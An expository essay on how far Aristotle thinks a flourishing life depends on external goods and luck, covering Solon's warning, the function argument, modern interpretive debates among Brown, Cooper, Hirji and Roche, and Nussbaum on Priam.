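# How far a flourishing life depends on external goods, luck and vulnerability

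## Flourishing, external goods and luck: the terms of the question

How far a good human life depends on luck is one of the oldest problems in Western ethics. Nobody chooses where they are born or fully controls their health, income or how long their friends and children live. Some Greek philosophers concluded that a good life must rest on something a person cannot lose through bad luck. Aristotle (384–322 BC) held that a good life consists in acting well but also needs friends, resources and some good fortune. *The Fragility of Goodness*, by the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum (1986), revived the dispute for modern readers, and much of the later argument starts from Aristotle or Nussbaum's reading of him.

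Aristotle started from a story in Herodotus (*Histories* I 29-32), in which Solon, the Athenian lawgiver, visits Croesus, the king of Lydia. Croesus had his servants show Solon the royal treasuries, then asked him who was the happiest man he had ever seen, expecting to be named himself. Solon named Tellus, an Athenian in comfortable circumstances. Tellus's city prospered, his grandchildren all grew up, and he died on the battlefield after routing an enemy, for which the Athenians honoured him with a public funeral. Solon put Cleobis and Bito second. They were young athletes from Argos who pulled their mother's cart forty-five furlongs to a festival because the oxen had not come in from the fields. Their mother prayed that the goddess would give them the highest blessing open to mortals, and they fell asleep in the temple and never woke.

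Croesus was furious that Solon ranked private citizens as happier than him. Solon replied that a life of seventy years contains 26,250 days, and no two bring quite the same events. He granted that a very rich man can satisfy more of his desires and better absorb a disaster. But a man of modest means whose luck holds avoids disaster altogether, and has his health and his children as well. Because his luck could still change on any day, Solon would not judge his life until it ended: "Call him, however, until he die, not happy but fortunate."

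Aristotle, in Book 1 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, asks what this advice could mean. If Solon meant that people are happy once they are dead, the advice is absurd, above all for someone who thinks, as Aristotle does, that happiness is a kind of activity. Perhaps Solon meant only that death makes it safe to say that a person *was* happy, since nothing more can go wrong. That is odd too. During the years when the person actually is happy, nobody may truthfully say so. (Aristotle doubts that death makes things entirely safe in any case, because people commonly think that the disgrace or ruin of a man's descendants counts for something against him.)

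Ignoring Solon also creates a problem. If observers revise their verdict whenever a man's fortune changes, they will call him happy, then wretched, then happy again, making him what Aristotle calls a chameleon. The puzzle arises because most people hold three beliefs that conflict: that happiness is lasting, that it depends on fortune, and that fortune changes. Aristotle responds by tying happiness mainly to virtuous activity, which he thinks is more durable than anything else people do. Whether this resolves the conflict depends on what he means by happiness.

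### Flourishing and virtue

Translators usually render Aristotle's word *eudaimonia* as "happiness". In *Luck and ethics*, the opening chapter of her book, Nussbaum warns that this badly misleads modern readers, who take happiness to be a feeling of contentment or pleasure. *Eudaimonia* means living a good life for a human being, and most Greeks thought of it as something a person does. "Flourishing" is the better translation. Aristotle reports that nearly everyone equates flourishing with living well and doing well, but people disagree about what it consists of. Some say pleasure, some wealth, some honour, and the same man will say health when he is ill and wealth when he is poor.

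Aristotle sets conditions on what can count as flourishing. It must be something people always choose for its own sake, never as a means to something else. It must also be self-sufficient, by which he means that it makes a life desirable and lacking in nothing. He adds that such a life is lived with parents, children, a wife, friends and fellow citizens, not alone. "Self-sufficient" can also have a much stronger meaning, that a life needs nothing outside the person's control, and much of the later dispute depends on which meaning a philosopher has in mind. Aristotle also rejects honour as the goal of life, partly because it depends on the people who bestow it, whereas the good ought to be a person's own and hard to take away. So he expects flourishing to resist luck to some degree even before he has said what it is.

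His positive account comes from what philosophers call the function argument. In the version that Aristotle gives in chapter 7, it has five steps.

1. If something has a function, its good lies in performing that function well. The good of a flute-player, as a flute-player, is to play well.
2. Human beings have a function. Carpenters and shoemakers have one, and so do eyes, hands and feet, so it would be strange if a human being as a whole had none.
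3. The human function must be something special to humans. Plants also feed and grow, and animals also perceive. That leaves a life of action involving reason.
4. A good lyre-player does the same thing as any lyre-player, only well, and to do a thing well is to do it with the excellence that belongs to it.
5. The human good is therefore virtuous activity of the soul. If there is more than one virtue, the activity must show the best and most complete of them.

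The "soul" here is whatever makes a living thing alive, including growth and perception. "Virtue" translates *aretē*, which also means excellence. It covers settled excellences of character, such as courage and generosity, and excellences of intellect, such as practical wisdom.

The second step is the weakest. Aristotle puts it as a string of questions, and the fact that hands and shoemakers have functions doesn't show that human beings have one. The third step is also open to doubt, since people use reason to cheat one another too, which is just as distinctively human. A reader can reject the argument and still find the conclusion attractive on other grounds, and Aristotle later checks the conclusion against what people commonly say about happiness.

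Two features of the conclusion allow luck to affect whether a person flourishes. First, flourishing is an activity, so having a virtue is not enough. A person could be brave and generous but spend a lifetime asleep, or in the worst misery, and Aristotle thinks nobody would call that person happy except to defend a thesis at all costs. He compares this to the Olympic Games, where only those who compete can win the crown. Illness, poverty or prison can stop a person from exercising the virtues. Second, the activity must fill "a complete life", because one swallow does not make a summer. Bad luck can disrupt that activity at any point over those decades.

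### Goods and luck

Aristotle adopts from earlier thinkers a division of goods into three classes. Goods of the soul include the virtues and their exercise. Goods of the body include health, strength and good looks. External goods are those outside the person, such as money, friends, children, reputation and political power. He places flourishing among the goods of the soul, which he regards as goods in the fullest sense, but says it evidently needs external goods too, because fine actions require resources and some losses spoil a life.

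Aristotle's own list of what flourishing needs mixes bodily and external goods, placing beauty alongside good birth and good children. For convenience, this report follows him and uses "external goods" for everything outside character and intellect, including bodily goods, except where the difference between illness and poverty matters.

The most useful definition of luck is Nussbaum's in *Luck and ethics*, which counts as luck (*tuchē* in Greek) whatever happens to a person without being their own doing. Luck in this sense need not be random or uncaused. Plagues and shipwrecks have causes, but they are still luck for the people they kill. Another person's choice can also be luck. A friend's decision to move abroad is the friend's own doing, but it is good or bad luck for whoever stays behind.

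Most real events involve both choice and luck. Tellus chose to fight near Eleusis, but he did not choose the blow that killed him or the fact that his grandchildren survived childhood. Nussbaum leaves out of her inquiry the luck of being born with the abilities that a good life requires. The omission matters, because someone born without them may never flourish at all, but it keeps the question manageable.

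### What luck might affect

People who ask whether luck matters in ethics may be asking whether it affects how well a person's life goes, how good a person is, or what a person deserves blame for. If a surgeon loses the use of her hands in an accident, her life probably goes worse. Her character may stay the same, or years of bitterness may change it. Nobody would blame her for the injury.

The moral luck debate, which Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel began in the 1970s, is about blame. It starts from the idea that people can be morally assessed only for what depends on factors under their control, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the Control Principle. Everyday judgement seems to break this principle constantly. If two drivers forget to have their brakes checked and the brakes fail, but only one of them has a child in the road ahead, most people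 blame that driver more. Nagel distinguished luck in results, circumstances, character and prior causes, and argued that if we subtract all of it, the area of moral judgement shrinks to "an extensionless point". Williams's best-known case, in the essay *Moral Luck*, which The Information Philosopher reproduces, is a painter he calls Gauguin, who neglects people with claims on him to pursue his art. Williams argues that only success can justify this choice. The debate remains open, and some philosophers deny that luck ever changes what people deserve. Experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery give them some support. Participants who compared a harmful and a harmless case side by side tended to find both agents equally blameworthy. Those who saw only one case assigned more blame if it was the harmful one, mostly because they thought that agent had been more negligent.

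A philosopher can answer the question of blame either way without answering the question of how well lives go. Kant held that a good will which achieves nothing, through no fault of its own, still shines like a jewel, and one can accept this while admitting that bad luck ruins people's lives. Williams makes a related point at the start of his essay, where he says that certain ancient schools hoped to make a sage's whole life immune to luck. He thinks few people have shared that hope since, and that it gave way to the more modest idea that one kind of value, moral value, is immune. The terminology can be confusing, because the publisher describes the 2001 edition of *The Fragility of Goodness* as a study of ancient views about "moral luck", using the term broadly enough to cover the whole subject.

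The question here is how well a life goes. How good a person is also matters because, on Aristotle's account, flourishing consists in acting virtuously, so anything that damages a person's virtue also damages their flourishing. The classicist Bernard Knox, who reviewed Nussbaum's book for The New York Review of Books in December 1986, noticed that she uses "goodness" for both the ethical quality of a life and its happiness or enviability. Luck can obviously affect how happy or enviable a life is. Knox says the Greeks in general thought luck could also affect a life's ethical quality, a claim that a follower of Kant will resist.

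### Nussbaum's question and Pindar's vine

*The Fragility of Goodness* examines the ambition in Greek thought to use reason to make a good human life safe from luck. Nussbaum asks how much luck the Greeks believed people can live with, and how much they *should* live with if they want the best life open to a human being. She considers several ways in which luck affects a life. People can lose the friends, lovers, political roles and possessions on which their good depends. Their commitments can clash, so that they must fail one to keep another. Their appetites and emotions tie them to things they do not control. On her reading, the tragic poets insist on all this, Plato tries in his middle dialogues to protect the good life from luck, and Aristotle returns to much of what the poets saw.

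The revised edition (Nussbaum, 2001) adds a new preface to the otherwise unchanged text of 1986. Patrick O'Sullivan (2002), reviewing *The Fragility of Goodness* for the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*, learned a good deal from it but thought that Nussbaum forced some of the texts to fit her three-stage story. His most relevant complaint is that Aristotle's praise of contemplation, a seemingly solitary activity, in the last book of the *Ethics* sounds much more like Plato than Nussbaum would wish. Hers is one of several readings of Aristotle, and they have to be judged against his texts.

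The book opens with lines by Pindar, a poet of the fifth century BC who made his living by praising athletes. Human excellence, in Nussbaum's translation, "grows like a vine tree, fed by the green dew". (Sententiae Antiquae's *The Growth of Virtue and Needs of Friends* has the Greek with a different translation, in which the plant is a tree.) The next lines are about needing friends, most of all in hardship but also in joy, when we look for someone to trust. Nussbaum explains that a vine must come from good stock but also needs mild weather and competent keepers, and that people likewise need decent circumstances, freedom from catastrophe and other people. This is a problem for a poet of praise, since it is unclear how much credit people deserve for excellence that depends partly on things outside their control. Nussbaum contrasts the tenderness of the plant with the hardness of a gem, an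 image close to Kant's own for the good will.

The vine also shows that needing a good is different from being vulnerable to losing it. A vine in a well-kept greenhouse needs as much water as it did on the hillside, but there is hardly any chance that it will go without. People can also lose goods they do not need. Croesus could have lost a roomful of gold and still had everything he needed.

A separate claim is that a good is valuable *because* its owner can lose it. People need friends, and friends die, but neither fact settles whether friendship would be worth any less if friends were certain to survive. Nussbaum is drawn to the idea that part of the beauty of human excellence lies in its vulnerability, but in her opening chapter she qualifies it with "perhaps" and "we suspect", and the idea needs its own argument.

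## Why Aristotle says a good life needs friends, money and standing

After defining flourishing as virtuous activity, Aristotle spends chapters 8 to 12 of Book 1 checking the definition against what people commonly say about happiness. He can easily accept most of it, including that the happy person lives well, that happiness has something to do with virtue, and that it is pleasant (he thinks virtuous people enjoy acting virtuously). But people also say that happiness takes money, friends and a good family. If flourishing is just acting well, it isn't obvious why someone who acts well in poverty, or without children, should flourish any less.

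His reply fills only a few lines at the end of chapter 8 (1099a31-b8 in the standard numbering), and scholars disagree about how even those fit together. Set out in steps, the argument of Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, runs:

1. Fine actions are impossible, or not easy, without the proper equipment.
2. For people do many fine actions by means of friends, wealth and political power, which they use as tools.
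3. And the lack of certain other things, such as good birth, good children and beauty, spoils blessedness.
4. For a man who is very ugly, or low-born, or alone and childless, is not altogether happy. He is perhaps even less so if his children or friends are thoroughly bad, or were good and have died.
5. So flourishing needs external goods in addition.

"Fine" translates *kalos*, which covers whatever is noble or admirable. Aristotle adds that the need for external goods explains why some people mistake happiness for good fortune.

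The argument has a gap, since it begins with actions and ends with flourishing. Eric Brown, in *Wishing for Fortune, Choosing Activity* (2006), fills it with Aristotle's definition of flourishing as virtuous activity, which implies that flourishing needs whatever virtuous activity needs. Brown also notes that Aristotle says only "impossible, or not easy" in the opening premise, so the argument can show only that flourishing is impossible or not easy without external goods. Brown thinks that is all Aristotle means by "needs", just as people say they need a car to get to a campus ten miles away when they could cycle or jog.

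The step about tools is fairly easy to accept. A magistrate can't reform a court without holding office, and nobody can pay a friend's ransom without money. A follower of Socrates might object that virtuous activity is just whatever a virtuous person would do in the circumstances, however bad, and so requires no particular equipment. Aristotle evidently has more specific and more ambitious actions in mind. The argument is harder to accept for good birth, good children and beauty, which nobody uses as tools in the way that people use money.

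### Whether external goods are parts of flourishing

Aristotle's mention of good birth, children and beauty can be read in two ways. He may mean that lacking them also makes fine action harder, or he may be making a separate point, that a life without them is worse in itself.

Suppose a woman's grown son dies. On the narrow account, which holds that flourishing is virtuous activity alone, his death makes her flourish less only by affecting what she does and how well she can do it. On the inclusive account, she has also lost part of what her flourishing consisted of, so she would be worse off even if she went on acting exactly as well as before.

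Brown's case for the narrow account starts with the Greek text. Aristotle says that fine action needs equipment, then gives an explanation that begins with "for" and is split in two by a pair of particles meaning roughly "on the one hand" and "on the other". The first part covers tools and the second covers birth, children and beauty, so both ought to explain why fine action needs equipment. Many readers in English miss this and take the remark about birth and beauty as a separate argument about happiness.

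Brown argues that the surrounding chapters are consistent with the grammatical evidence, which wouldn't settle the question if they contradicted it. When Aristotle asks in chapter 9 whether happiness comes by luck or by effort, he repeats his definition and says it makes the answer clear. In chapter 10 he says that Solon's puzzle also supports the definition. Chapter 13 opens by again defining happiness as activity in accordance with complete virtue. This would be an odd way to proceed if he had decided that wealth or children were parts of flourishing.

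Aristotle's texts also offer support for the inclusive reading. Roche (2014), in *Happiness and the External Goods*, reads the definition in chapter 7 as a rough sketch, as Aristotle calls it, that later chapters fill in. Near the end of chapter 10, Aristotle asks what prevents us from calling someone happy who, over a complete life, acts with complete virtue and has an adequate supply of external goods. Roche takes this as a revised statement of what happiness is. Jimenez, in *Aristotle on Enduring Evils While Staying Happy*, adds a passage from the *Rhetoric* (I.5) in which Aristotle lists good birth, friends, wealth, children and honour among the "parts" of happiness. The *Rhetoric* is weaker evidence, because in it Aristotle tells public speakers what their audiences believe, and he may not share every opinion he records.

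Brown reasonably answers that in chapter 10 Aristotle is explaining when we may safely call a living person happy. To judge whether someone will keep acting virtuously for a complete life, we have to know whether their resources will last, so external goods matter to that judgment even if flourishing consists only of virtuous activity.

Aristotle's followers in antiquity, the Peripatetics, also disagreed about whether external goods are parts of happiness. *Exemplier 4 Aristotle English version* (2016), a selection of ancient texts in translation, includes a report that the school of Critolaus described the goal of life as "completed from all the goods", meaning all three of Aristotle's classes of goods. The ancient writer reporting this objects that only the activities of virtue are parts of the goal. He prefers to say that the goods "activate" the goal, because virtue uses them. Aspasius,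 an early commentator on the *Ethics*, likewise denied that happiness needs external goods as parts.

One reason for favouring the inclusive account is that friends and health seem worth having for their own sake. Many scholars on both sides have assumed that, if they are, flourishing must include them. Brown rejects this inference. A man who bakes a cake for his friend wants the friend to have something good, purely for the friend's sake. He can still choose to bake it because it is the right thing to do, and acting well can still be the aim that organises his life. In fact, he wouldn't be virtuous unless he valued his friend's good for itself.

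The text of Book 1 therefore favors the narrow account. But on that account, Aristotle must explain how ugliness or the loss of a child could get in the way of acting well. Jay Elliott doubts that anyone has managed this. He concludes that even what he considers the most sophisticated attempt to combine the two claims, by Daniel Russell, fails. If the claims can't be combined, he argues, philosophers should either depart from Aristotle far more radically or take much more seriously the Stoic view that virtue is enough for happiness.

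### Normal settings and frustrated wishes

John Cooper made the best-known attempt to meet the obligation in a 1985 article, reprinted in his essay collection (Cooper 1999). He argues that good birth, beauty and good children put a virtuous person in the normal circumstances for exercising the virtues. Without them, a person may have every virtue and behave impeccably but will have fewer of the usual occasions for acting well. His example is temperance, the virtue that governs bodily pleasures. A very ugly man attracts few sexual partners, so his temperance has less to regulate, and on Cooper's view its exercise is less full and fine than a better-looking man's.

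Cooper is officially an inclusive reader, but an unusual one, because he counts external goods as part of happiness only because virtuous activity needs them. He found support in Alexander of Aphrodisias, an ancient commentator who compared virtue to a craft. A flute-player can play in conditions he would never choose, but the goal of his craft is to play in the conditions he would choose, healthy and with the flutes he wants.

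Botros called Cooper's example of temperance "ludicrously contrived". Brown thinks this ridicule misses the point, because Cooper only has to show that good looks and family connections extend the range of fine things a person can do, and they plainly do in a society that admires such advantages.

In *External Goods and the Complete Exercise of Virtue in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, Sukaina Hirji (2020) raises a more damaging objection to Cooper. Wealth may give people more chances to be generous, but peace and comfort give them fewer chances to be brave. If what matters is having many occasions to exercise the virtues, a political prisoner under torture is better placed for courage than a contented citizen. Cooper could exclude the prisoner by counting only "normal" settings, but he would then need a reason, other than their being usual, to think those settings are better. Hirji also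 finds Cooper's account of bereavement implausible. He says a child's death damages happiness by preventing what parent and child might have done together, but it is natural to think the loss is bad partly because the child was valuable.

Brown accepts Cooper's point about social opportunities but thinks it covers only half of what Aristotle says. In chapter 10 Aristotle says that great misfortunes spoil blessedness because they "bring pains and impede many activities", and Brown takes the pain seriously. Brown's account depends on a distinction Aristotle draws in Book 3 between choice and wish. We can choose only what we think we can bring about by our own efforts, but we can wish for anything, including immortality or a particular athlete's victory. We can only wish for noble birth, beauty and good children. People can choose to have children, but, as Socrates liked to point out, some of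 the greatest Athenians had worthless sons.

A virtuous person values things correctly, and so wishes for friends, health and good children for their own sake. Some of these wishes go unfulfilled, which is painful. Aristotle holds that a fully virtuous person acts with pleasure, so this pain makes the activity less perfectly virtuous even when the person does the right thing. People therefore need external goods for psychological as well as social reasons, and those who value things correctly are among the most exposed to disappointment.

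Aristotle ranks the person who has no contrary desires above the one who has them and masters them. Many modern readers will find this backwards, because they admire someone more for doing right through grief or exhaustion. Cooper considered a psychological explanation but rejected it because he thought misfortune would then have to damage a person's character, whereas Aristotle describes people who keep their character and lose their happiness. Brown replies that grief can make it harder to act well without making anyone a worse person. That seems right, and it will be familiar to people who have worked through a bereavement.

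Hirji objects that Brown has only moved the problem. The virtuous person wishes for good children because good children are valuable. An explanation of why losing one is bad should therefore start with the child's value, since the parent's pain is a response to that value.

### The value of what one aims at

Hirji looks for a better answer in the *Politics* (7.13), where Aristotle redefines happiness as the "complete exercise" of virtue and says that the exercise must be unqualified. He contrasts this with virtuous actions that are merely necessary, such as just punishment. A judge who sentences a criminal acts from virtue, but it would be better if no city needed such sentences. The finest actions produce something good rather than just removing something bad, as punishment does. Aristotle adds that a good man would make noble use of poverty, disease and other misfortunes, but that blessedness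 lies in their opposites. He also makes fun of those who think external goods cause happiness, as if a brilliant performance on the lyre were due to the instrument and not to the player's skill.

An earlier interpreter, Robert Heinaman, concluded that virtue is complete only in favourable circumstances. Nearly all courage in war would then be incomplete, since no sensible person wishes to be in a battle, yet Aristotle says in Book 10 that political and military actions stand out among virtuous actions for their fineness. Hirji thinks that whether virtue is complete depends on the end a person aims at. Health and knowledge are good for human beings as such, while a diet of thin broth or the amputation of a limb is good only for someone already in trouble. On this view, virtue is complete when a person aims at something good as such, and incomplete when they can aim only at the least bad result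 available. A soldier who holds the line to win peace for his city exercises courage completely. If defeat is certain and he fights to the death because the alternative is slavery, he is just as brave but does not exercise his courage completely.

Aristotle's discussion of mixed actions in Book 3 follows a similar pattern. A ship's captain throws his cargo overboard in a storm, or a man does something shameful because a tyrant is holding his family. Each chooses correctly, but neither would choose such a thing except under threat. Hirji compares the two men to a shoemaker who has only scraps of poor leather. She makes the best shoes anyone could make from the scraps, and this takes great skill, but they aren't the shoes her craft exists to make.

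On this account, external goods matter because people who lack them repeatedly face situations where every option is bad. Good children provide some of the closest and longest friendships in a life, and someone who acts for such a friend's flourishing aims at something good without qualification. The parent of a vicious child may have to choose between punishing him and watching him get worse. Beauty matters because people need some physical attraction, or at least no repulsion, to form close attachments. Aristotle discusses elsewhere whether a man who smells terrible can keep his friends. To show why birth matters, Hirji imagines a virtuous man from a poor Black neighbourhood who can support his family only through demeaning work below a living wage or by selling drugs at the risk of his life.

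This account explains why good fortune generally helps virtue, which Cooper struggled to do, and it includes the child's value in the explanation. When a good child dies, the parent loses someone worth acting for. The account's weak point is the distinction between producing good and removing bad. Safety is the absence of threat, and much of what people call doing good consists in preventing harm. Hirji rightly replies that Aristotle clearly distinguishes things that are good as such from things that are good only in bad conditions. But we still have to decide which of them a given action aims at. It is unclear why the captain's end should be destroying the cargo when it could just as well be saving the crew. Hirji admits that this is hard and leaves it unsolved. The same doubt affects whole professions, such as surgery. A surgeon spends her career amputating limbs and removing tumours, and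 whether her exercise of virtue is complete depends on whether we say that her end is the operation or the patient's health.

### What "controls" a flourishing life

Roche's account depends on a sentence from chapter 10. In it, Aristotle denies that doing well or badly depends on fortune, says that human life needs good fortune in addition, and then says that virtuous activities *control* happiness. The Greek adjective is *kurios*, which can mean "authoritative" or "decisive". Roche argues that virtuous activity can control happiness without being all that happiness consists in. Aristotle often calls one thing more *kurios* than another, which allows other things to matter too. On this reading, virtuous activity is the primary component of happiness. It also determines whether other goods benefit a person, because only a virtuous person reliably uses wealth or power well.

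On this reading, a good person whose luck fails can stop being happy without becoming miserable, because misery comes from vicious action, which the good person will not commit. Roche suggests that Aristotle's view of pleasure explains why someone who can still act virtuously, but only with difficulty, would stop being happy. In Book 7 Aristotle describes pleasure as unimpeded activity. He says that no activity is complete when something impedes it, that happiness is complete, and that the happy person therefore needs bodily goods, external goods and luck.

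Brown reads the sentence about control very differently. When Aristotle mentions the need for good fortune, he adds "as we said", which refers back to chapter 8. On Brown's reading, that chapter explains that external goods matter because activity needs them. Roche's explanation from impeded activity also doesn't require an inclusive account. If activity is incomplete when something impedes it, a narrow reader can say that misfortune does harm only by spoiling the activity.

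An inclusive account also has trouble with self-sufficiency. In chapter 7 Aristotle says that happiness is the most desirable thing, and that we should not count it as one good among others, because adding even the smallest good to it would then make it more desirable. If external goods are parts of flourishing, it is hard to see why one more friend or a slightly larger house wouldn't improve it. Some inclusive readers answer that flourishing already contains every good, but that would mean hardly anyone has ever flourished. An inclusive reader would do better to adopt a principled limit on how many external goods are enough, and Hirji offers her own account partly to provide one.

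### The generous pauper and the brave prisoner

Aristotle says in Book 10 that a generous person needs money to act generously, because nobody can see a wish and even unjust people pretend to wish to act justly. He measures generosity by the giver's means, so someone who gives a little out of very little may be more generous than a rich man who gives a fortune, but someone who has lost everything has nothing to give. According to *Aquinas on Virtue and the Goods of Fortune*, Thomas Aquinas also thought that the generous cannot successfully exercise their virtue without at least some wealth, and he treated external goods as instruments of happiness that form no part of its essence.

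All four interpreters can accept that poverty can prevent generosity. Cooper would say that the pauper lacks the ordinary setting for it. Brown can add that it is painful to want to help a friend and be unable to. In Hirji's example, someone wants to pay a virtuous friend's medical bills, which is as good an end as any could be, and money is simply the means to it. Roche can say that poverty impedes the activity without having to count money as a part of happiness. Poverty blocks only one virtue here, and perhaps not permanently. The pauper can still be just or loyal, and Jimenez thinks that a virtuous person who loses resources will often find new ways to act well with less.

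The interpreters disagree much more about a political prisoner who endures torture and gives nobody away. She shows more courage than most people ever do. Yet Aristotle says in Book 7 that those who call a good man happy on the rack are talking nonsense. So a successful reading has to explain how she can act so well and still not flourish.

Cooper can point out that the prisoner can't vote, raise her children, feed a friend or enjoy a meal in moderation, so she lacks the full range of virtuous activity even if she has more than her share of one kind. This is a good answer about her life as a whole, but it gives no reason to rank her courage itself below a free citizen's. Brown can say that pain spoils her activity. But Aristotle says that wounds and death are painful to the courageous man, who endures them because it is fine to do so. If pain always made virtuous activity second-rate, courage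 would nearly always be second-rate, in war as well as in prison.

Hirji's verdict depends on what the prisoner can achieve. In one of her examples, a guard orders an inmate to beat another prisoner or take the beating himself. He takes it, and she classifies this as avoiding a greater evil, which makes his courage real but incomplete. Suppose instead that the prisoner's silence protects a movement that goes on to free her country. She is then aiming at something good without qualification, and Hirji says that such an action is a complete exercise of virtue even in the most adverse circumstances. If so, two prisoners who suffer equally and behave equally well could differ in how fully they exercise their courage because of political facts outside their cells. Hirji also leaves open whether the agent must achieve the good end or only aim at it, and if success is necessary, luck has even more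 influence over who flourishes.

Roche has the simplest explanation. The prisoner is not wretched, because she keeps what controls happiness, but pain and confinement impede her, and she lacks bodily goods. Jimenez takes a similar view, asking whether a misfortune leaves room for fine action and whether that action can make up for the suffering. Death in battle can leave such room. Aristotle says that a storm at sea or a fatal illness does not, because there is nothing to fight and nothing fine about dying that way. Torture falls between these cases, because the prisoner has something to resist, but the pain may be too great for any action to make up for it.

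Much of the puzzle comes from judging a life by its most impressive moment. Aristotle requires activity over a complete life, and a person in a cell can do very little from one year to the next. That is enough to explain why the prisoner doesn't flourish, even if her courage has no flaw and she never did anything finer than keep silent.

### How much is enough

Aristotle thinks a good life needs less than his list suggests. In Book 10, chapter 8, he says that happiness doesn't take many things or great things, and that people can act finely "without ruling earth and sea". Private citizens seem to him to do as many worthy acts as rulers, or more. He cites with approval Solon's description of the happy as people with moderate external means who had done fine things. Brown warns against using this passage to defend Aristotle from the charge of snobbery, because it occurs in a discussion of the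 philosopher's life, and Aristotle thinks a philosopher needs less than a politician does.

Aristotle also says in Book 7 that too much good fortune hinders happiness, and that perhaps we shouldn't then call it *good* fortune, because its limit depends on what happiness requires. He doesn't explain how it does so, but other passages suggest some answers. In the *Politics* he says that good fortune and leisure tend to make people insolent, and that those who live in plenty have a special need of justice and temperance. Jimenez collects passages in which he says that honour, wealth and power are good by nature but harm people who are foolish, unjust or self-indulgent, much as a healthy person's diet harms someone who is ill.

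The narrow account explains this well. If external goods matter because they serve virtuous activity, people have enough when they can act well, and anything more may distract them or need looking after. Cooper says only that the right amount lies in a vaguely defined middle range, and Aristotle probably would not have wanted more precision. How much a person needs depends on the person and the activity. Someone might need a fortune to fund a public festival but very little to be a good neighbour.

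### What remains without the aristocracy

Aristotle's list reflects the society he lived in. In the *Rhetoric*, he defines good birth as descent from an old or indigenous people whose early leaders were distinguished and which has continued to produce distinguished men. He writes throughout about men. In the same book of the *Politics* from which Hirji draws her distinction, he recommends that slaves farm the land of the ideal city, so the citizens' leisure for fine action would depend on the labour of people with hardly any chance of it themselves. His virtues include magnificence, or spending large sums well, and greatness of soul, the virtue of someone who rightly thinks himself worthy of great honours. According to a 2015 review in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*, two contributors to *The Cambridge Companion to Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics* disagree about greatness of soul. Helen Cullyer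 argues that Aristotle doesn't necessarily restrict ethics to the very wealthy, while Daniel Russell worries that he might.

Brown grants that the argument of chapter 8 works best on aristocratic assumptions. A man can't act as a leading aristocrat unless others recognise him as one, and he needs good children to carry on the family's honour. If fine action means acting in that role, it strictly requires good birth. The argument is weaker on a less exalted idea of fine action, where good birth only makes acting well easier.

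Hirji is partly right that the list is not hopelessly aristocratic. Race and class still affect whether other people trust someone, what work that person can get, and how often they must choose between bad options. This supports the claim that standing matters for acting well. It doesn't show that there is anything good about having distinguished ancestors, and Hirji says that if Aristotle thought so, modern readers will probably disagree with him. Aristotle also lists beauty, but his explanation refers to a man who is *very* ugly, so he may only mean that people need to look reasonably presentable.

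The reasons these goods matter suggest a way to revise Aristotle's list. Some goods are on it because of human nature. People everywhere get ill and hungry, and no one can be generous without something to give. Others are on it because of how a particular society treats its members. If low birth limits what people can do only because their neighbours look down on it, they would no longer need good birth once the contempt ended. Health, a modest income, friends worth acting for, and enough standing to be listened to would stay on the list.

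## How far bad luck can damage a good life

Anyone who needs friends, health and some money to flourish can lose them, and may then stop flourishing. Aristotle accepts this, but he thinks it happens far less easily than Solon feared. He argues this in chapters 9 to 11 of Book 1 of the Nicomachean Ethics, where he first asks where flourishing comes from and then what can destroy it.

### Aristotle's answer to Solon

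In chapter 9 Aristotle asks whether people come to flourish by learning, by training, through some god or by luck. He leaves the gods to another inquiry and argues that flourishing does not come by luck. He says it would "strike a false note" if the greatest and noblest of goods did, and that it is better for people to get it by effort, since then anyone whose capacity for virtue is unimpaired could have it. This argument is weak, because an arrangement can be better without being the one that exists. He has a stronger argument from his definition of flourishing as virtuous activity. Nobody can simply receive such activity, because nobody else can do a person's acting for them. For the same reason he denies that a child can flourish yet, and holds that people who call a child happy are congratulating the child on its prospects.

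In chapter 10, Aristotle adds that virtuous activity is more stable than anything else people do, even scientific knowledge, because those who flourish engage in it more continuously than in anything else and so don't forget how. A geometer who gives up geometry for ten years will forget much of it, but almost every day calls for some fairness or patience. This stability answers the chameleon problem, because observers don't have to change their verdict on a person each time that person's fortune changes.

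Small pieces of good or bad luck make no difference to how a life goes. Many great strokes of good luck make it "more blessed", both by adorning it and by giving the person something to use well. Many great misfortunes crush and maim blessedness, because they bring pain and hinder activity. Even then, something fine shows through when a person bears them calmly out of greatness of soul, and not because they can't feel pain.

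Aristotle then argues that a good person can never become wretched:

1. What people do determines the character of their lives.
2. So a life becomes wretched only through hateful and base actions.
3. A truly good and wise person will never do such things, and will make the best of any circumstances, as a good general does with whatever army he has.
4. So such a person will never become wretched, "though he will not reach blessedness", in Jimenez's version of the text, if he meets with fortunes like Priam's.

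Ordinary misfortunes will not end a person's flourishing, but many great ones will. Recovery then takes a long time, if it comes at all, because the person has to achieve many fine things again. It has to be slow if flourishing consists in activity over a whole life. A widow of thirty may have time to build another household and new friendships, while an old man probably does not.

Chapter 11 deals with the worry that a dead man's descendants might disgrace him. Aristotle concedes that the fortunes of friends and descendants may affect the dead in some way, but thinks the effect is too slight to make a happy person unhappy or an unhappy one happy. He says that whether a misfortune strikes the living or the dead matters even more than whether the crimes in a tragedy take place on stage or before the play begins.

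Solon refused to call anyone happy before death. Aristotle replies that we may call living people happy if they act with complete virtue, have enough external goods, and will go on living this way and die accordingly. He concedes more to Solon than he admits, because nobody can check the last condition in advance. An observer who calls a fifty-year-old happy may be right but can't be certain. Aristotle still avoids the absurdity he complained of, that nobody may truthfully call people happy while they are happy.

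### What Priam loses

Priam was the last king of Troy. When he was old, the Greeks killed most of his sons, sacked his city, and then killed him. In the eleventh chapter of *The Fragility of Goodness*, Nussbaum calls him a good test case because he presumably had a stable, virtuous character and had acted on it for decades. She points out that circumstances can hamper or entirely prevent a person's activity by removing its means or the people it is directed towards. Priam suffers both losses. He has no army or treasury left to rule with, and most of the sons he was a father to are dead.

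Scholars disagree about whether Priam stops flourishing. Aristotle says that the *eudaimōn* (flourishing) person will never be wretched, but won't be *makarios* (blessed) with luck like Priam's. W. D. Ross and H. H. Joachim, influential twentieth-century commentators, thought the two words marked a real distinction. On their reading, flourishing is activity in accordance with virtue, and blessedness is that activity plus the gifts of fortune, so Priam loses only his blessedness and keeps his flourishing, along with everything he could be praised for.

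Their reading has some support in the chapter. Aristotle says that the happy person will be happy throughout life, and he describes misfortune as crushing blessedness. The reading also fits the narrow account of flourishing, at least if Priam's activity survives. But Nussbaum distrusts it because it so closely resembles Kant's distinction between moral worth and happiness, and she suspects that commentators wanted to make Aristotle morally respectable. She may well be right about their motive, but that doesn't show that they misread him.

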